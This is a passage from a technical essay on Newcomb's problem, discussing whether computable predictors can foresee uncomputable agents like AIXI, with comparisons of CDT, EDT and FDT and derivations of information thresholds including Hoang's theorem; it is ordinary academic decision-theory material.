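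### Aaronson's simulation argument

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wanted to take one box and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, he imagines a player who starts thinking about a summer camp, counts the letters in some names, and takes one box because the total is odd. To foresee that choice, a predictor would have to know practically everything about the player, so Aaronson thinks it must run a full copy of the player, and that the player may be that copy.

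How likely does the player have to think it is that it is the simulation? Call that probability *s*, and suppose that both copies care only about the real player's money. If this copy is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is the real player, taking one box forgoes $1,000. One-boxing has the better expected effects when

$$s \times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1 - s) \times 1{,}000,$$

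which holds whenever *s* is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This is ordinary causal reasoning, with no need for subjunctive dependence.

The argument depends on what the copies care about. When a reader asked what the simulated player would find in its box, Aaronson replied in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* that the argument implicitly gave both copies the same goals. A simulation that cared only about its own winnings would have no reason to fill somebody else's box.

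Readers also doubted that the predictor needs a full copy of the player, since it has to forecast only one choice. Aaronson answered that the player *could* base that choice on any memory, so whoever can predict it can predict the player's other choices too. But most players won't choose that way. One reader added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, a predictor would only have to check whether the player accepted it. That objection seems to me decisive for many players, and it applies especially to an agent like AIXI, which follows a fixed rule and has no childhood memories to base its choice on.

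No program can copy the agent outside the world, so *s* is zero if the agent knows what it is. It has to be very sure, because a doubt of one in a thousand is enough to reverse CDT's advice. It can't become that sure by testing itself on halting questions. For any finite list of such questions, some ordinary program has all the right answers stored in it, though a predictor might have trouble finding that program.

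Another reader suggested choosing a random program, then taking one box if the program halts and both if it doesn't. A predictor that simulated this player might never finish. Someone replied that the predictor could assume the program halts, because if it never does, the player waits forever and never makes a choice that exposes the mistake. This reply works for humans but not for an agent with a halting oracle, which learns at once whether the program halts and can take both boxes if it doesn't. Such an agent could outwit the predictor, but it might not profit, because Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty for players it expects to choose at random and could treat this one the same way.

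### Why the one-boxers are richer

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that FDT agents tend to leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars. They think it would be strange if the correct theory of rational choice were one that people should hide from their loved ones.

The best-known reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to David Lewis (1981), is that problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour. On this view, a CDT agent can't help being a CDT agent, and it is easy to invent a game that punishes the followers of any theory. Two-boxers, as Yudkowsky presents them, argue that a superintelligence might also pay people a million dollars to believe that the sky is green, and that this would not make the belief reasonable.

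Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some games are unfair. If a predictor rewarded only people who chose the option that came first in the alphabet, nobody should adopt "alphabetical decision theory". They count a game as fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, and Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever the reason. But they have no formal definition of fairness. A game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent seems unfair to that agent, even though its rules refer only to actions.

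Schwarz thinks that this notion of fairness already favours FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the player can't control. Among players who face the same contents, the one who takes both boxes always gets $1,000 more. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the fact that they tend to face fuller boxes. Schwarz accepts that an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build might care about this, but doesn't think it shows what a player should do once the box is there.

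Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, makes a similar point with a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Tom, who always carries out his threats, straps on a bomb and makes his neighbour Joe shine his shoes. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and Tom, who can see this, leaves him alone. One day Tom threatens him again by mistake. Joe ignores the threat, and both die. Chappell argues that Joe's disposition to ignore threats was worth having, but that acting on it that day was disastrous.

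A commenter objected that Chappell's examples reward or punish a way of thinking, whereas theories like FDT are meant for a world that responds only to what people would do. The objection is a fair answer to another of Chappell's examples, in which a demon tortures rational people, but it is less convincing about Joe, since Tom does respond to what Joe would do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the uncomfortable consequence in a blackmail case of their own. Their FDT agent refuses to pay $1,000 even after receiving the letter and with $1,000,000 at stake, provided that the chance of a blackmailer sending such a letter to someone who won't pay is below one in a thousand.

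### What FDT recommends to an inaccessible agent

This dispute about how to measure success doesn't arise for an agent with no link to the box, because one-boxers no longer find more money in it than two-boxers do.

Nor do the theories disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT choose alike if the act causes every correlation between itself and the rest of the agent's model, apart from its correlation with the agent's own decision function. In that case

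$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[V \mid \mathrm{do}(a)] = \mathbb{E}[V \mid \mathrm{do}(F = a)].$$

A predictor that bases its prediction on a random number meets this condition, so these one-boxers accept the two-boxing argument's conclusion on the strong reading. But they would question whether a predictor could be that ignorant.

They would also want to be clear about what has to be missing. Aaronson considers a player who takes one box with probability *p*, and a predictor who knows *p* and fills the box with the same probability. The player's average winnings are

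$$1{,}000{,}000\,p^2 + 1{,}001{,}000\,p(1-p) + 1{,}000\,(1-p)^2 = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p),$$

which is highest when *p* is 1. Once *p* is settled, the act itself carries no information about the box, because the chance of a million is *p* either way. The rule behind the act still makes a difference of up to $999,000. To satisfy an FDT agent, the argument for two boxes has to exclude a link between the box and the agent's rule, and not just a link between the box and the act.

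FDT's advice is less clear if the predictor has never seen the agent's specification but has a record of its past games. The same decision function produced those earlier moves from different inputs. It is unclear whether the agent, when it supposes that its function returns "one box" now, should also suppose that it played differently then. Schwarz raises this question about FDT in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no worked-out method for answering it. If the agent holds the record fixed, a forecast based on the record is fixed too, and the agent takes both boxes. If it supposes that the record changes as well, it may have a reason to take one.

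### Commitment before the prediction

Even a CDT agent would like to be a one-boxer if it could become one early enough. Yudkowsky uses this to answer Nozick, who asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the one with the disease gene.

In Yudkowsky's example, a gene causes both throat abscesses and a liking for chewing gum, but gum protects people whether or not they have the gene. Among those with the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among those without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. This problem differs from Newcomb's even by CDT's standards. A CDT agent has no reason to bind itself in advance not to chew, but it would bind itself to take one box before the predictor examined it, because doing so would *cause* the predictor to fill the box.

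Two-boxers can accept all of this and still take both boxes when they have made no commitment. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Aaronson's post, called the puzzle a standard case of *time inconsistency*, in which it is best to be a one-boxer until the predictor collects its last data and to take both boxes afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a defect in CDT, since an agent who follows the theory should abandon it for future problems of this kind but keep it for those already under way. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency as rational. An FDT agent needs no commitment because it already acts as it would have committed itself to act.

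AIXI can't consider changing its own decision rule. Its code isn't in the environment, so no environment program describes an action that rewrites it. AIXI's formula also has a maximum at every later step, so it plans on the assumption that it will keep choosing whichever action looks best at the time, and no action it can take now removes those maxima.

However, it can change what they will favour. Suppose that before the prediction AIXI deposits $2,000 with someone in the environment, who will return the money only if AIXI takes the opaque box alone. Taking both boxes now gains $1,000 and loses $2,000, so taking one box is better whatever the opaque box contains. A predictor who sees the deposit only has to know that AIXI prefers more money to less, and needs no access to its computation. Every step from the deposit to the full box is ordinary cause and effect, which AIXI's environment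 programs can represent, so AIXI could plan the whole sequence and collect the million.

The deposit creates a different game, in which two-boxing no longer dominates. It also gives the predictor evidence about the agent's choice, which strong inaccessibility rules out. If the predictor can't see the deposit, or fills the boxes according to a random number, the agent gains nothing by making the deposit and gives up the extra $1,000 it could have had by taking both boxes.

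## Whether a computable predictor can foresee an uncomputable agent

Weak inaccessibility means only that the predictor can't run the agent. The predictor may still be able to work out the agent's choice in some other way, which can be surprisingly easy when there are only two options. Yet much of the appeal of two-boxing for an all-powerful agent comes from the thought that an ordinary computer can't foresee what a hypercomputer will do.

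### One value of an uncomputable function

A function is uncomputable if no single program gives the right value for every input, but any particular value may still be easy to find. In this game, the agent's answer is either "one box" or "both boxes", and a one-line program can print either, so some ordinary program certainly gives the right answer.

Leike and Hutter make a similar observation about AIXI's entire lifetime. If the agent lives for a fixed number of cycles, it has only finitely many distinct policies over that time. The best one therefore fits in a finite table, and an ordinary program could look up every action there. To make a meaningful claim about computability, they have to treat AIXI as a function that takes the length of its lifetime and returns a policy. The difficulty is producing the right table. Newcomb's predictor needs only one entry from it and some reason to think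 that entry is correct.

The agent's goals can supply that reason. Anyone can predict that a perfect chess player who wants to win will beat a beginner, even if they can't predict its moves. The win is easier to predict than the moves because many different moves lead to it. Newcomb's predictor has to forecast an act rather than an outcome, but the agent has only two acts to choose from. If the agent's way of pursuing money clearly favours one of them, a predictor who knows this also knows what the agent will do.

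### A predictor that runs the agent

The first case is a cautious predictor that obtains the agent's source code and simulates it for a long but finite time. It fills the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes one box before time runs out. A deterministic agent can never win $1,001,000 from this predictor, because the box is full only if the same agent has already taken one box in the simulation. But the predictor can still wrongly leave the box empty, so an agent that would have settled on one box just after the time limit gets nothing.

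AIXI has no source code that a computer could run to the end. Even if it did, the predictor could not finish simulating AIXI if AIXI knew how the predictor works. AIXI would simulate the predictor before choosing, so the predictor's simulation of AIXI would have to include AIXI's simulation of the predictor, which would include another simulation of AIXI, and so on. *Newcomb's Paradox*, an essay that writes the puzzle as a set of equations, points out that a predictor can run a copy of an agent only if the agent is simpler than its environment. When the simulation doesn't finish, the predictor gives up and leaves the box empty. AIXI foresees this, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000.

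A program whose first instruction was to take one box from any predictor of this kind would finish immediately and find the million. A hypercomputer that began with the same instruction could also get the million, because an ordinary computer could simulate it that far. AIXI can't add the instruction to its own rule because it can't consider rewriting itself, and this seems to be why it loses the money.

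But this predictor doesn't foresee AIXI's choice. It leaves the box empty for every agent it can't simulate to the end, including those that would have taken one box, so its forecast for AIXI is correct only by default. As long as the predictor can't follow the agent's reasoning, the contents of the box don't vary with the agent's choice, and CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes. If every computable predictor worked like this, uncomputable agents would be unpredictable in the sense that the two-boxing argument requires.

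### A predictor that proves what the agent will do

A more capable predictor can skip the simulation and look for a proof. Suppose that it has the agent's specification, and that the agent knows how the predictor works and can run it. Suppose also that the agent treats the contents of the box as settled when it compares its options, as a CDT agent does. The predictor can then reason as follows:

1. The agent can run the predictor, so it will have worked out whether the opaque box is full before it chooses.
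2. If the box is full, one box pays $1,000,000 and both pay $1,001,000, so the agent will take both.
3. If the box is empty, one box pays nothing and both pay $1,000, so the agent will take both.
4. The agent will therefore take both boxes, whichever of these it finds.
5. A forecast of one-boxing would be wrong, and a forecast of two-boxing would be right.
6. An accurate predictor must therefore forecast two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty.

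The agent runs the predictor, finds that the box is empty, takes both boxes, and leaves with $1,000.

The proof avoids the endless regress of simulations, even though the agent and the predictor reason about each other. Lines 2 and 3 cover everything the agent might find, and the agent responds the same way in both cases. The predictor can therefore finish the proof before it knows its own forecast.

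Lines 2 and 3 are also just the dominance argument. A predictor that knows an agent accepts this argument has a short proof that the agent will take both boxes. The agent's computing power doesn't make the proof longer.

*Newcomb's Paradox* reaches the same result with algebra. Let *U*(1) be the money the agent gets for taking one box and *U*(2) the money for taking both. The agent picks whichever is larger, and the forecast *f* has to match its pick. There are two possibilities to check:

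$$f=1:\quad U(1)=1{,}000{,}000,\quad U(2)=1{,}001{,}000,\quad \text{so the agent picks } 2$$

$$f=2:\quad U(1)=0,\quad U(2)=1{,}000,\quad \text{so the agent picks } 2$$

The first contradicts its own forecast, which leaves only the second. The essay finds it misleading to call this a proof that two-boxing is rational, as people often do, and gives another example to show why. A predictor puts money in whichever of two transparent boxes, P and Q, it expects the player to leave behind. The forecast is correct only if the player takes the empty box, which nobody would advise. The equations describe what has to happen if the predictor is right, not what the player should do.

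Another objection to the proving predictor is that if the agent can always deduce that the opaque box is empty, the predictor might as well leave it empty and put up a notice saying so. Newcomb's problem doesn't normally tell the agent that. However, the proving predictor would fill the box for an agent that it could prove would take only that box, while the cautious simulator wouldn't do so for an agent whose reasoning it couldn't finish running. The proving predictor's forecast therefore depends on what sort of agent it is facing, even when the agent can deduce the forecast. FDT and CDT disagree about whether that dependence should matter to an agent that already knows the box is empty.

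### Three agents that can run the predictor

The proof depends on how the agent responds to what it discovers. The table below compares the maximiser in the proof with two other agents that can run the predictor.

| Agent | Choice if the forecast is "one box" | Choice if the forecast is "both boxes" | Correct forecast | Winnings if the forecast is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, treating the contents as settled | Both | Both | Both boxes | $1,000 |
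| Constant one-boxer | One | One | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent that does the opposite of the forecast | Both | One | None | No correct forecast exists |

The last agent resembles the program D in Turing's proof, which runs a supposed halting-tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The agent needs only enough time to run the predictor and then contradict its prediction, not an oracle. So no predictor can be right about every agent that can run it. *Newcomb's Paradox* concludes that for a correct predictor to exist, "Either the knowledge has to be restricted, or the choice".

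An all-powerful agent could behave like this, but it would have little reason to if it only wanted money. When the forecast is "both boxes", disobeying means leaving $1,000 behind to take an empty box. Even if no forecast can be correct, the predictor must still either fill the opaque box or leave it empty. If it leaves the box empty, the disobedient agent gets nothing, while the maximiser takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

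In other games, wanting money can make the same agent impossible to predict. In the game with boxes P and Q, a maximiser that knows which box holds the money will take that box, so every forecast is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better than taking one under either forecast, so a computable predictor can foresee the maximiser's choice.

As before, the agent could also defeat this predictor by making its choice depend on a halting question, if the predictor's axioms can't settle that question, because the predictor would never find a proof. But if the predictor leaves the box empty whenever its search fails, the agent again gains nothing by being unpredictable.

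### When more computing power costs money

Decision theorists call this situation *agent simulates predictor*. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of it as a challenge to updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that ordinarily takes one box. The predictor has only a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, while the agent can simulate the predictor in full. After running the simulation, the agent no longer regards the forecast as depending on its own reasoning, so it takes both boxes. It gets only $1,000 because the predictor foresaw that it would reason this way.

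*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turns the problem into a pair of proofs. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA's theorems are true. One player reasons with ZFC but can search only proofs up to some length *N*, while the other is limited to PA but can search all PA proofs, however long.

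In both versions, the agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000. If there isn't one, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the act in the first proof it finds. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the box only if it proves that the agent takes one box.

Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC with proofs of limited length and the predictor uses PA with proofs of any length. The agent can't carry out the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that it will take one box if and only if PA proves that it will. If PA proves this, it is true, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if the agent takes one box, PA can prove it, because the agent's search is finite and a proof can list every step. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that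 either act leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box, which the predictor has filled.

Now suppose the predictor and the agent exchange axioms and search powers. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can trace all of it and prove what is in the opaque box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000 and takes both. If the box is empty, the best outcome it can prove is $1,000 from taking both, so it also takes both. The predictor can prove all of this within its limit, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

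In the second version, a computable predictor provably foresees what an uncomputable agent will do. An ordinary computer could carry out the predictor's finite search, but the agent needs a halting oracle to know when an infinite search will find nothing. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* extends the construction to stronger oracles, following an idea by Jessica Taylor. There too, the predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes under either forecast, and leaves the opaque box empty.

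These two versions don't isolate the effect of computing power, because the players also exchange axioms. One reader of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* pointed out that the agent doesn't know whether the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right. The same reader still found the result worrying. The agent proves that taking one box would lead to $0 and never proves that it would lead to $1,000,000, although the predictor would have rewarded an agent that reliably took one box.

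In the first version, the agent has to reason about the boxes' contents through their connection with its own choice. In the second, its extra power lets it find out the contents directly, treat them as fixed, and ignore the connection that would have made it rich.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a bargaining game with a similar outcome. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT is a very powerful predictor and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1. Because the agent predicts the human's choice accurately, the human gains something like the advantage of moving first.

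An agent could avoid the problem by not using all the power it has. It might skip the long simulation and choose by general reasoning that a weaker predictor can follow, or it might run the simulation and ignore the result. Either method could turn it into the constant one-boxer in the table. But it is hard to find a general rule for when an agent should ignore something it knows, since information about the world is usually worth using. AIXI has no such rule, and its formula always uses whatever information its percepts provide about the environment.

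### What the predictor needs to know about the agent

The proof shows that weak inaccessibility isn't enough to make the agent unpredictable. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* why being able to run the agent isn't essential. An exact copy is the most vivid example of a logical connection between an agent's choice and its environment, but such connections can arise whenever others have information about the agent's decision procedure and act on what they expect it to do.

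The predictor only needs to know that the agent wants the money and treats the boxes' contents as settled when it compares its options. In the version above, it also needs to know that the agent can work out the forecast. Someone who knew these facts could write out the proof without knowing AIXI's equation or understanding what a halting oracle does.

Middle inaccessibility blocks the proof, which uncomputability alone can't do. It hides the specification, so the predictor can't reason from it at all, and lines 2 and 3 have no support. The predictor could still leave the box empty for every powerful stranger, but under that fixed policy the contents wouldn't depend on this agent's choice.

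### Computing power without the necessary data

To carry out line 1, the agent has to run the predictor, so it must know the predictor's program and input. Hypercomputation doesn't supply either. An oracle can answer a question about a program the agent can write down, but it can't identify which of many possible programs the predictor runs.

Even after watching several gigabytes of webcam footage of a house, AIXI couldn't predict, hours ahead, exactly where each raindrop would land on the roof. Nor could it work out the owner's DNA or the details of a predictor that the owner might build. If the owner rolled a die, thermal noise and quantum fluctuations may have affected the result after a couple of dozen bounces, and learning which of the six faces came up would give AIXI log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of information.

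A weaker predictor can therefore know something that an all-powerful agent doesn't, and more computation won't necessarily fill the gap.

However, a rough model of the predictor could be good enough, since noise in its circuits doesn't matter if it never changes the forecast. The agent might also infer the forecast from the predictor's competence. If it knows that the predictor has the agent's specification and reasons well, it can expect the predictor to find the six-line proof. It would then be fairly sure that the opaque box was empty without looking inside or simulating anything.

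If the agent can't tell what is in the box, line 1 fails, but part of the proof still holds. An agent that holds the probability of a full box fixed while comparing its options expects $1,000 more from taking both, whatever that probability is. A predictor can therefore prove that a CDT agent will take both boxes without knowing what probability the agent assigns to a full box. The proof needs only the agent's belief that the contents are already settled and its rule of holding them fixed. The same proof works for AIXI if nearly all the weight in its mixture goes to environment programs that treat the contents as fixed.

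The proof fails for an EDT agent, because that agent doesn't hold the probability fixed. If it can't work out the forecast but believes that the predictor reasons accurately from the agent's specification, it treats its own choice as evidence about the box. It will then take one box, and a predictor that can prove this will fill that box. So "both boxes" isn't the only correct forecast for a money-maximising agent.

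If an EDT agent learned enough to run the predictor, EDT would advise it differently. An agent that is certain what the forecast is, and certain that the forecast is correct, also knows which act it will perform. The other act then has probability zero, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that probabilities conditional on such an act are undefined. If the agent instead gives each act at least a small probability while remaining certain about the boxes' contents, it takes both boxes, just as it would if they were transparent. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty, so the extra information costs the agent $999,000.

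## How well the predictor must know the agent for the problem to arise

A predictor that can prove what the agent will do needs no further information about it. A predictor that fills the box at random has no information about the agent, and CDT, EDT and FDT then all recommend taking both boxes. Many predictors fall between these extremes and have some clue about the choice. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, but an EDT agent takes one box if the clue is good enough. The clue doesn't have to be very good, and its value depends on what the agent already knows about itself.

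### The 50.05% threshold

Let *R* be the prize that may be in the opaque box, *r* the certain prize in the transparent box, and *q* the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice the agent makes. For an EDT agent, taking one box is worth *qR* and taking both is worth (1 − *q*)*R* + *r*. One box is better when

$$qR > (1-q)R + r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r}{2R}.$$

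With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the last term is 1/2,000, so the threshold is 50.05%. Neal notes that if the opaque prize were only ten times the transparent one, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time. If the opaque prize were a billion dollars, the threshold would be 50.00005%. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) states the general result that EDT recommends one box once the opaque prize is large enough, as long as the predictor does better than blind guessing. EDT recommends two boxes whatever the stakes only if the predictor has no information about the agent's choice.

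Nozick didn't expect the threshold to matter in practice. He presumed in 1969 that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. At that accuracy, though, an EDT agent would value one box at $600,000 and two boxes at $401,000, and Neal thinks many people would take one.

The formula assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, drops this assumption by averaging the probabilities the agent assigns to a correct forecast if it takes one box and if it takes both. The average must exceed the same 50.05%.

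A predictor's overall success rate can be much higher than this average. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first thought that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two-boxing every time and be about 90% accurate. That predictor would be right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, so its average accuracy across the two groups would be exactly 50%. Because its forecast is the same for everyone, it contains no information about anyone's choice.

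Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, mention a related mistake that the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out. Even if 90% of a predictor's forecasts come true, it may not have correctly forecast 90% of one-boxing choices. Suppose it forecasts one-boxing for 10 of 1,000 players, 9 of whom take one box, and two-boxing for the other 990, 891 of whom take both. Then 90% of each kind of forecast comes true, but 108 players take one box, and the predictor has filled the box for only 9 of them, or about 8%. An EDT agent that regarded itself as a typical player would still take one box, but it would expect about $83,000 rather than $900,000.

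### How small a leak would matter

The argument for two boxes has a causal half and an evidential half. To see how easily a leak of information would overturn the evidential half, take a predictor that fills the box 30% of the time, whatever the agent does. Now suppose that with a small probability ε it learns the agent's choice in advance and fills the box accordingly. Then

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one box}) = 0.3(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon, \qquad P(\text{full} \mid \text{both boxes}) = 0.3(1-\varepsilon).$$

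The difference would be ε even if the 30% were another figure. Taking one box therefore gains ε times $1,000,000 on average and loses $1,000, so an EDT agent takes one box when ε is above one in a thousand. If the predictor learned the choice in one game out of 500, one-boxing would be worth $1,000 more on average than two-boxing.

An agent's doubts about its own inaccessibility matter as much as real leaks of information to the predictor. According to EDT, an agent should take one box even if it is 99.8% sure of strong inaccessibility and thinks there is only a 0.2% chance that the predictor foresees its choice perfectly.

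A CDT agent can similarly be unsure whether its choice affects the contents of the opaque box. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no such influence, but only the opaque box if they couldn't rule it out. But by the same calculation as before, a CDT agent that thinks there is a chance ε that its choice determines the contents still takes both boxes as long as ε is below one in a thousand. For an agent outside the world, the influence would have to run backwards in time or depend on some trick with the boxes.

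The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information. If the agent is equally likely to make either choice, a forecast that is right 50.05% of the time carries about 0.0000007 bits about that choice, and strong inaccessibility has to exclude even that little information.

People reveal far more about how they will choose. Neal discusses an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), in which 40 people answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemma games and then faced Newcomb's problem for small stakes. The experimenters told them that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers. No such program existed, and 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers from those answers. They chose the rule after seeing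 the same 40 people's choices, so it would probably be less accurate with new players, but its accuracy could fall a lot and still be above 50.05%. A record of unrelated games, which middle inaccessibility allows, can therefore be enough when the players are human.

A predictor can be highly accurate even when the act itself is not evidence about what is in the opaque box. In an example of Neal's, half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, and forecasts each group's more common choice, is right 80% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the opaque box is full, and the act that the player's random device then selects doesn't change that inference.

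In this case, the information leaked to the predictor is about the agent's rule. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* compares rules that tell an agent to take both boxes with different probabilities. Raising that probability increases the agent's expected winnings from the $1,000 prize, but may also make the predictor more likely to forecast two-boxing. If raising the probability of two-boxing by one percentage point always raises the probability of that forecast by more than a thousandth of a percentage point, the best rule is never to take both boxes. The critical ratio is again *r*/*R*.

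### Hoang's theorem about a predictor with more data

So far the predictor's accuracy has been a given number. Hoang (2020) derives it in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* from what the predictor knows about the player that the player doesn't.

Hoang divides the player into an *epistemic system*, which forms beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to its data, and a *decision system*, which makes the choice. The epistemic system is uncertain what the decision system will do, so it assigns a probability to each option. It can also compare the expected rewards given each option, as EDT does, but the decision system won't necessarily pick the better one.

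The predictor uses a large body of data about the player and the world to calculate a probability ω that the player will take one box. It then tosses a coin that has probability ω of landing heads, and fills the opaque box if it lands heads. Hoang assumes the player believes that the predictor follows Bayes' rule, started with the same prior probabilities as the player, and has all the player's data and possibly more.

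Because the player lacks the extra data, it doesn't know ω, but it has expectations about it. Let *p* be the player's own probability that it will take one box, and let σ² be the variance of ω in the player's eyes. A large σ² means that the player expects the extra data to move the forecast a long way from *p*, in one direction or the other. Hoang's Theorem 2 is that the epistemic system prefers one box if and only if

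$$\frac{r}{R} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that a player who learned ω would adopt it as its own probability of taking one box, since ω comes from the same prior and at least as much data. The average of ω must therefore be *p*. For any particular ω, the probability that the player takes one box *and* the box is full is ω times ω, and the probability that the player takes both *and* the box is full is ω(1 − ω). Averaging over ω and dividing by the probability of each choice gives

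$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one box}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\omega^2]}{p} = \frac{p^2+\sigma^2}{p} = p + \frac{\sigma^2}{p},$$

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{both boxes}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\omega(1-\omega)]}{1-p} = \frac{p-p^2-\sigma^2}{1-p} = p - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-p}.$$

(The last printed line of Hoang's proof of the second formula, Lemma 5, has a 1 where the first *p* should be. The statement of the lemma is correct.)

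Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{p} + \frac{\sigma^2}{1-p} = \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

One-boxing gives up the small prize, *r*, but raises the probability of getting the large prize, *R*. This gives the theorem that one-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing when *R* times the increase in probability is at least *r*.

The denominator, *p*(1 − *p*), measures the player's uncertainty about its own choice, and σ² is the part of that uncertainty that the player expects the predictor's extra data to remove. The fraction also equals the correlation between taking one box and the opaque box being full. With the standard prizes, EDT favours taking one box if that correlation is at least 0.001.

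If the player thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so σ² must be at least 0.00025 and σ at least about 0.016. σ would be about 0.016 if the player expected the predictor's forecast to be either 51.6% or 48.4%, with equal chances. The next table gives the smallest σ that makes one-boxing as good as two-boxing for several values of *p*.

| Player's probability of taking one box | Smallest σ | Chance of a full box given one-boxing | Chance of a full box given two-boxing |
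|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0158 | 50.05% | 49.95% |
| 10% | 0.0095 | 10.09% | 9.99% |
| 1% | 0.0031 | 1.099% | 0.999% |
| 0.01% | 0.0003 | 0.110% | 0.010% |

The last two columns always differ by a tenth of a percentage point. In the first row, the two chances correspond to a predictor that is right 50.05% of the time, so Hoang's condition agrees with the simpler threshold.

### What the agent knows about the predictor's data

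If the player believes that the predictor has exactly the same data as itself, ω is certain to equal *p*, so σ² is zero and EDT recommends two boxes however large the opaque prize is. Hoang also proves that σ² never shrinks as the predictor gains data. If the player becomes convinced that the data leave the predictor almost certain one way or the other, the fraction approaches 1, and EDT recommends one box whenever *R* is larger than *r*. For instance, if ω is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.01, one-boxing is worth $980,200 and two-boxing $20,800.

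If the player instead knows everything the predictor knows, it can work out ω for itself and is uncertain only about the coin. If the coin toss is independent of the player's choice, the box is equally likely to be full either way, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT also recommends both if the predictor uses no coin and fills the box when ω is at least one half, because the player then knows what is in the box. However, Hoang points out that somebody with still more data might have biased the coin, in which case the player's choice could again be evidence about the toss.

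A calculation by Neal shows the effect of learning what the predictor knows. In a population, 80% of people belong to a large group and 20% to a small one. In the large group 5% take one box, compared with 55% in the small group. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the large one. It is right about 77% of the time, both for one-boxers and for two-boxers. Players who don't know their group should trust that figure, so under EDT, one box is worth about $770,000 to them and both boxes about $231,000. But a player who knows how the predictor works, and knows that it belongs to the large group, has a 13.9% chance of a full box whatever it does, so one box is worth $139,000 and both are worth $140,000.

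These results strengthen the argument for two-boxing under middle inaccessibility, where the predictor has a record of the agent's past games but not its specification. The agent remembers those games too, so the record gives the predictor no advantage. The predictor may also have statistics on how players with similar records went on to choose. If the agent has seen the same statistics, it has all the relevant data, and EDT recommends taking both boxes even though the predictor has some skill. A human might miss what the data implied, but the agent would not, because it has the computing power to perform Solomonoff induction exactly.

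If the predictor has statistics that the agent hasn't seen, σ² may be above zero. It doesn't have to be far above zero for EDT to recommend one box.

### A shared prior and imperfect self-knowledge

Hoang's assumption of a shared prior doesn't fit this agent well. The agent's prior is Solomonoff's mixture, which no ordinary program can compute, so a predictor inside a computable world can only approximate it. The agent might also be better than the predictor at interpreting the same data, in which case it has no reason to adopt ω as its own probability.

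The theorem can do without a shared prior if ω is replaced by something less demanding. Let ω be simply the chance that the predictor fills the box, however it arrives at that chance, and let *A* be 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 if it takes both. As long as the choice has no connection with the contents except through ω,

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one box}) - P(\text{full} \mid \text{both boxes}) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, A)}{p(1-p)},$$

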